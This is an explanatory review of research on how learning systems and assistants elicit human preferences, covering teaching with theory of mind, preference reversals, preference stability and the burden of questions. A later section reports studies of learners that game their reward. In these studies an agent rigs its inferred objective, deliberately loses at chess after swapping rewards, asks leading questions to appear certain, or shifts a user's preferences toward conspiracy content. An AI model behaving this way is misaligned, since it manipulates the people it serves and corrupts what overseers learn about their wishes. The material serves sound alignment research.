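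- With *confirmation bias*, people look for evidence that fits what they already expect. This teacher expects the learner to talk about red and blue, so she may misinterpret a statement about diamonds.

The learner keeps several models of the teacher, each assuming a different amount of bias, and gives more weight to those that predict which cards she chooses. It then compares its actual belief with its estimate of what she thinks it believes. If the two are close, it makes an ordinary statement about its confidence. If they are far enough apart, it adds an *understanding statement*, in which it acknowledges what she seems to be teaching and names an alternative it has not ruled out. In a test with a simulated biased teacher, the learner became 99% sure of the correct teacher model.

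The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed the results from 30, excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught three learners: the one with second-order theory of mind and two that did not model the teacher. To make the comparison fairer, these two could also make two statements at once, though only about their own confidence. One did so when the second-order model would have triggered an understanding statement, and the other did so at random times.

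The main measure was how much information each card gave the learner, as a share of what the best card would have given. After two-statement feedback, people chose significantly more informative cards for the learner with the nested model than for either of the others. Timing also seems to have mattered, since after single statements, the two learners whose feedback followed the nested model's timing both did better than the one with random timing. People rated the usefulness of the nested model's feedback at 3.62 on average, compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

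These gains did not make the sessions take significantly less time or make people more confident. People also didn't spend less time thinking about each card or waste fewer cards after the learner knew the rule. They needed somewhat fewer cards in total, but the overall difference between the three learners fell just short of statistical significance. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple, since many participants found a good strategy whichever learner they had. Some couldn't tell the learners apart. The study supports second-order theory of mind as a way to give better feedback, but doesn't test it as a way to choose questions, because this learner only made statements.

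### When several people teach the same learner

A teacher can also be wrong about what the learner knows because someone else has been teaching it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) gives the example of a household robot that learns to set the table. On Monday, one family member teaches it where the cutlery goes. On Thursday, another shows it where to put the mugs, and the first then teaches it about mugs again.

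Mirenzi and Admoni let the teacher choose the comparisons. A learner that asks which of two arrangements is better doesn't know the answer, so it gains at most one bit on average. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a pair that rules out three-quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is worth two bits. But she has to know what those possibilities are. The paper calls the gap between the learner's belief and the teacher's idea of it *drift* and measures it in bits:

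drift = log₂(possibilities the teacher thinks remain ÷ possibilities that really remain)

Suppose a couple share the trip assistant, which started with eight equally likely sets of preferences. He has already taught it enough to rule out four of them, but she doesn't know this, so the drift is one bit. She picks a comparison that rules out six of the original eight and expects it to convey two bits. If those six include the four he ruled out, the assistant goes from four possibilities to two and gains only one bit. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that the learner always gains at least the number of bits the teacher expects minus the drift, if answers contain no errors and rule possibilities out completely.

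Their learner reduces the drift with understanding statements. In each one, it shows the teacher two arrangements and marks the one it believes is better, the same form she uses to teach it. The paper compares two ways to choose these pairs. One summarises the learner's average belief. The other uses second-order theory of mind, in which the learner estimates what the teacher thinks it believes and picks the true statement that corrects her view as much as possible. In the example, the assistant would tell her about the four possibilities he had ruled out. She could then choose a comparison that ruled out three of the remaining four.

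In simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. The table shows how many rounds the learner needed, for each feature in the objective, to reach the researchers' accuracy target.

| Who chose the comparisons | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner, using its own belief | 1.6 |
| Teachers who didn't know what the others had taught | 1.1 |
| The same teachers, with second-order statements | 0.95 |
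| Teachers who always knew the learner's belief | 0.8 |

With 20 features, the learner would need about 32 rounds if it asked the questions, 22 with uninformed teachers and 19 with second-order statements. Statements of the learner's average belief helped with ten features, but with 20 or more they were no better than no statements.

In the study with people, the largest in this section, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher who always knew what the robot believed, and they could not see what the co-teacher taught. Each participant taught eight of the 16 rounds in each of three conditions: no statements, average-belief statements and second-order statements.

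Second-order statements brought the robot's final belief significantly closer to the true objective than no statements or average-belief statements did, but the effects were small. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores, the average improvement was 0.30 over no statements and 0.24 over average-belief statements. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 62% of people would do better with second-order statements than with none.

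The robot's final belief also depends on what the co-teacher taught, so the researchers separately measured how much each participant's own rounds reduced the robot's expected loss from acting on a wrong objective. On this measure, second-order statements were still better than no statements, but not significantly better than average-belief statements. The evidence is therefore reasonable that telling people what the learner believes helps them teach it, but weaker that the learner needs a nested model to decide what to tell them. Participants also completed rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse these, so its evidence that teaching is faster than answering comes only from simulations.

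### How deep to go

Each additional level of nested reasoning makes the calculation much larger because it repeats inference and planning inside the existing steps. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* explains that inference and planning each require the other. To infer what a person believes from her answer, the learner has to work out what she would plan to say under each possible belief. To plan its next question, the learner has to predict how she will interpret that question.

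Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that solving an I-POMDP of level *l* requires solving on the order of *M<sup>l</sup>* ordinary POMDPs if the agent considers up to *M* models of the other at each level. With ten models, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 10,000 at level 4, and each is already hard to solve. With unlimited nesting, no program can compute the exact solution in finite time. An agent that stops at a finite level can compute an exact solution if the problem has a fixed number of steps, but it may fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply.

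Several shortcuts reduce the computation that I-POMDPs require. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) introduces general methods that use random samples to find approximate plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent with a simpler model, whose computation grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. This model assumes that the other agent can observe its surroundings fully. The assumption suits agents with good sensors, but it would be a poor one for a traveller trying to guess what an assistant believes, because she can't observe that belief. Callaghan and colleagues avoid the most demanding computation by using the I-POMDP only to track beliefs and choosing statements with a simple rule. Even so, they say that they would have to reduce the computation before using the method on more complex tasks.

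Extra depth is also wasted if people don't reason that far. Keurulainen and colleagues trace the idea of levels to models of how people play games, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson tested in 1995. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong reported that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted people's choices in many games. Someone who takes no steps ignores how the other players think, and someone who takes one step responds to players who take none. So a level 1 human takes no steps, a level 3 human takes two and a level 5 human takes four. On those figures, many people would reach level 3 and few would reach level 5.

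But people may reason to different depths in games and in conversation. Players in many of these games are strangers who choose once and get no feedback, while a person answering questions shares a goal with the learner and sees several questions in a row. She also has a lifetime of practice at guessing why people ask things. The children who changed their answers were responding to something like a level 5 consideration, probably without calculating a Bayes factor. However, Hawkins and colleagues found no clear evidence that questioners in their animal game relied on the answerer to reason this way.

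The evidence from learning systems mostly concerns level 3. Habibian and colleagues' participants could tell from a robot's questions what it was unsure about, and Callaghan and colleagues' participants taught better when the learner corrected their idea of what it knew. Neither study tested whether people realise that a learner may be choosing its questions to reveal its belief. Keurulainen and colleagues propose looking for signs of deeper reasoning in people's behaviour. Someone who picks examples that contrast a learner's mistaken belief with the truth, as the simulated car buyer did, has probably noticed the mistake.

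A learner that can use sentences can take the simpler approach of stating its belief and then asking a question. The trip assistant could say, "I'm assuming that price matters most to you. Does arriving early matter too?" If the assumption is wrong, the traveller can notice this without modelling the assistant and correct it when she answers.

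## When questions change, burden or miss what people want

Every method so far assumes that the traveller has an objective before the assistant asks about it. She may misunderstand a question or answer it strategically, but what she wants stays the same. Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes a different view that grew out of two decades of research on decisions. In this view, people often construct a preference while they are answering. The evidence comes from pairs of questions that should produce the same ranking but don't.

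### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. The safer bet had a high chance of winning a modest amount, and the long shot had a lower chance of winning much more. People first chose a bet from each pair and later named a price for each bet separately. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher. If both answers came from one utility function, they would have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

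Those students only imagined the bets, but *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes a game played for real money on the balcony of a Las Vegas casino. A professional dealer ran it, and 44 people played it to the end, some more than once. They chose between the bets in 20 pairs, then priced all 40 bets one at a time. In one pair, the safer bet won 12 chips with probability 11/12 and otherwise lost 24, while the long shot won 79 with probability 2/12 and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average. The rules for selling a bet back to the dealer gave players a reason to state what it was really worth to them.

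| Bet the player chose (favourable bets only) | Times chosen | Times the player priced the other bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 229 | 185 (81%) |
| Long shot | 255 | 25 (10%) |

Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Kim, Seligman and Kable later tracked people's eyes during both tasks. People looked more at the odds when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing.

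Carelessness does not explain the reversals. In another of the 1971 experiments, 14 students made each choice three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. After choosing the safer bet, they still priced the long shot higher 56% of the time. After choosing the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher 11% of the time.

These reversals mostly go in one direction, so asking more questions would not average them out. A learner that uses the logistic model would expect it to, because it would treat the reversals as random mistakes. An assistant that asked only "Which trip would you take?" and one that asked only "What would you pay for this trip?" could each become confident of a different ranking for the same traveller.

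### Checking whether a preference is stable

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people's choices also depend on how information is worded and the order in which they see it. In a classic finding on wording, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than when they read about a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

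They then looked for similar effects in data that researchers collect to train language models. In one dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that differed only in wording, the ratings were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. In a second dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

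The same data also support the view that preferences are stable, since 71% of the ratings of equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences when one option is clearly better and people agree on what they are judging. A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is reworded or asked again later, predict what the person does, and fit with their related views.

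A learner can test the first two of these by asking the question again in a different version. Suppose 70% of travellers have a settled view about early starts and give the same answer to two versions of a question 95% of the time, while the rest answer each version at random. If the two answers agree, the probability that the traveller has a settled view rises from 0.70 to 0.82. If they disagree, it falls to 0.19, and the assistant should give little weight to either answer.

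The second question should come later and in different words. A traveller who remembers her first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, and one who hears the identical question again may think she got it wrong, like the children in the previous section who changed their answers. Changing the format, for example from a choice to a price, is a tougher test. Even then, the assistant can misunderstand consistent answers, for example if "convenient" means few changes to the traveller and a late start to the assistant. The assistant also still needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences, as described earlier.

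Discarding unstable answers can change the result. In the harm ratings, people with above-average consistency gave scores about 13 points higher than the others. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will also look consistent. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

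### Preferences people have not formed yet

Sometimes a person has no answer because she doesn't know enough to have a preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a distinction from economics to sort the features a shopper might be asked about. She can state a preference about some, such as price, immediately. She has to see examples before she can judge others, such as a neckline, and she needs an explanation of technical ones, such as the difference between two fabrics.

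The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and all of them asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. Different participants needed help with different features. The researchers counted any preference a participant wrote down, so the study doesn't show that these new preferences would pass the tests above.

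Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers who worked this way and had five language models help them find a particular item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start, but the pair succeeded only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. The models typically asked between six and ten questions and gave no explanations. Newer models may do better, but the test shows why asking more questions would not be enough on its own.

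### When the learner benefits from a particular answer

If a question can affect the answer, a learner may have an incentive to exploit this. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on this tendency in politics and personality. Suppose 70% of travellers don't mind an early start. The assistant can ask a neutral question, which 90% of travellers answer correctly, or it can ask, "You don't mind an early start, do you?", which gets agreement from 98% of those who don't mind and 88% of those who do. The assistant assumes that answers to both questions are 90% accurate.

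| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers who say they don't mind | 66% | 95% |
| Assistant's probability that such a traveller really doesn't mind | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True share of them who don't mind | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Uncertainty left on average, according to the assistant (bits) | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty left on average, with a correct answer model (bits) | 0.43 | 0.85 |

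If the assistant's training rewards it for ending the conversation with little uncertainty, it will learn to ask the leading question, even though nearly everyone gives the same reply and the answer reveals almost nothing. Expected information gain discourages leading questions, but only if the learner's answer model accurately predicts how people reply to them.

A learner that is rewarded according to the objective it infers has a reason to infer one that is easy to satisfy. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer becomes the child's objective. The banker's objective is easier to satisfy, so it yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's. Whether the child can exploit this difference depends on what it believes about its parents.

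| What the child believes | What choosing a parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other says | It can change the objective, but not in a direction the child can predict | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | It decides the objective | Riggable |

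Learning is *unriggable* if the learner cannot expect to push the result in any direction. To state this precisely, let a history be a full record of the learner's actions and the answers it received. The condition is that

sum over histories of P(history | how the learner acts) × (average reward function inferred from that history)

is the same however the learner acts. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the answers are only evidence about something already settled:

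P(objective | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(objective | world) × P(world | history)

The second case in the table fails this stronger condition. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child becomes certain of whichever answer it hears, so the facts of that world don't determine the objective before the child asks.

Riggable learning can make a learner act against every objective it is considering. If asking the mother incurs a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1, even though the penalty makes asking her worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small map where the parents, some money and a stethoscope were in different places. An agent that knew the mother would say banker still went to ask her before collecting the money, because only hearing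 the answer would fix its objective. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent avoided them and took the money. It calculated that this was worth 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1.

Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent should be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. It is still equally likely to end up rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

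The Bayesian learners in earlier sections assume that what a person wants is already settled. If their answer model is correct, the posteriors they could reach after any question average out to the prior. The leading question about early starts instead raises the assistant's average probability that a traveller doesn't mind them from 0.70 to 0.92, while the neutral question leaves it at 0.70. Designers could check for such a shift by comparing an assistant's average belief before and after each kind of question.

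Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the objective by what the person would have said if the learner had followed some fixed policy, such as always asking the mother. The trip assistant's objective could be however the traveller would have answered a standard neutral question, so asking a leading question would only give the assistant worse evidence. However, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, since a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Choosing the standard question is also difficult when preferences are constructed. In the casino, asking for choices and asking for prices would often have produced opposite objectives.

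### Objectives that change

A system can also change what a person wants, not just what she says. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on their state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially values this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100.

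A system that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will accept the first loss to get the later gains, if it has at least three steps. A system that maximises his initial reward function will leave him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when that system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding them to him and may prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise. Each one either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the best action.

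They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. An explanation of fabrics changes what a shopper wants, much as the conspiracy theories change what Bob wants, but few shoppers would object to it. The reward functions alone don't show which changes are legitimate, so designers have to make that judgement.

Preferences can shift even when nobody is trying to change them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people used an AI system every day for a month, and the share who would rather discuss personal issues with an AI than a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The increase was larger among people assigned personal conversations than among those assigned other topics.

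### Experiments on wording and leading questions

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of a question alone matters. They taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game, so that everyone had the same objective, and then had them compare pairs of routes. They asked some people which route they preferred, others which had "better immediate outcomes", and others which reflected "better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes led people to attend slightly but significantly more to the points scored along the route. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. With only nine people per wording, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

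The researchers see this as an opportunity, because a designer could word questions so that people answer the way the learner's model assumes. Training people to judge routes in a particular way had a much stronger effect. This is reasonable when the objective is known and only the way of expressing it is in doubt. But if a traveller is still working out what she wants, the same technique could decide for her.

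The closest experiment on leading questions from a language model tested memory rather than preferences. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people answered misleading questions about a robbery they had watched. A chatbot that generated its replies produced false memories in 36.4% of responses, compared with 26.8% for a scripted chatbot and 21.6% for a survey. The generative chatbot could confirm a wrong answer and build on it, which a survey cannot do. Preferences may be easier to sway than memories of a robbery, since there is often no fact to contradict the suggestion.

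Language models seem to ask few leading questions unless something encourages them to. In *SparkMe* (2026), a language model checked the questions from two automated interviewers and gave its lowest rating to only two questions from one and three from the other. This result is weak evidence about systems whose training rewards particular answers.

Even neutral questions can affect what people do next. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing and installing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a requirement the participant had been given, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations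 and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss errors in parts of the decision that the questions had covered.

The assistant used the users' answers, so its recommendations also suited them better. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of better recommendations. Either way, an assistant that asks good questions can't rely on the user to catch its remaining mistakes. Restating the requirements next to the recommendation could help the user notice them.

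### What questions cost the person

Most planning methods subtract a fixed penalty for each question. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) examined how many questions people will answer. Participants read about a product and then answered yes-or-no questions so that a system could find it, stopping whenever they liked. One version of the system replaced mistaken answers with the correct ones, while the other used whatever people said.

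| | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Median questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Each question took only four or five seconds, and nearly everyone in the first version called the questions easy. But 12–17% of answers were wrong, even though people had just read the product's description. A few questions accounted for most of the mistakes. When the system acted on wrong answers, people had to answer more questions, and less relevant ones, so a poor model of how people answer also increases the burden on them.

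In Zou and colleagues' *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), people answered a median of 12 questions per item, and 95% of their answers were correct. These participants were paid and knew exactly which product they were looking for. A shopper who is still deciding what she wants may find each question harder and give up sooner.

A learner may need fewer questions if each one is more informative. Keh, Chiu and Fried (2023), in *Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval*, built a system that tries to work out which of ten pictures a person has in mind. They compared yes-or-no questions with open ones, such as "What is the man doing?", in 40 games for each combination of question type and difficulty.

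| | Turns, yes-or-no | Turns, open | Accuracy, yes-or-no | Accuracy, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied pictures (easy) | 3.32 | 1.70 | 73% | 83% |
| Pictures sharing a subject (hard) | 3.38 | 2.73 | 68% | 73% |

Open questions helped less when the pictures were similar. They can also presuppose something false, as "What is the dog eating?" does when the picture has no dog. Keh and colleagues therefore added a "No Answer" button, and the system took its use as evidence that the picture contained no dog. A similar button would help a traveller who has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people can say "I don't know".

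Answering fewer questions does not always take less effort, since typing a sentence takes longer than clicking yes. In the photograph study, people using the trained assistant answered fewer questions but read and wrote more. The best type of question may also change during a conversation. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people mostly preferred questions about features, such as price or style, while their needs were vague. Questions about particular items became more useful once people had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

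Some questions waste effort at any stage. In Saracay and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already clearly said. People also differ in how much questioning they want. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that reactions to being asked varied more between users than between tasks. An assistant could start with an average penalty for each question, then lower it for a traveller who answers at length and raise it for one who replies, "Just book something."
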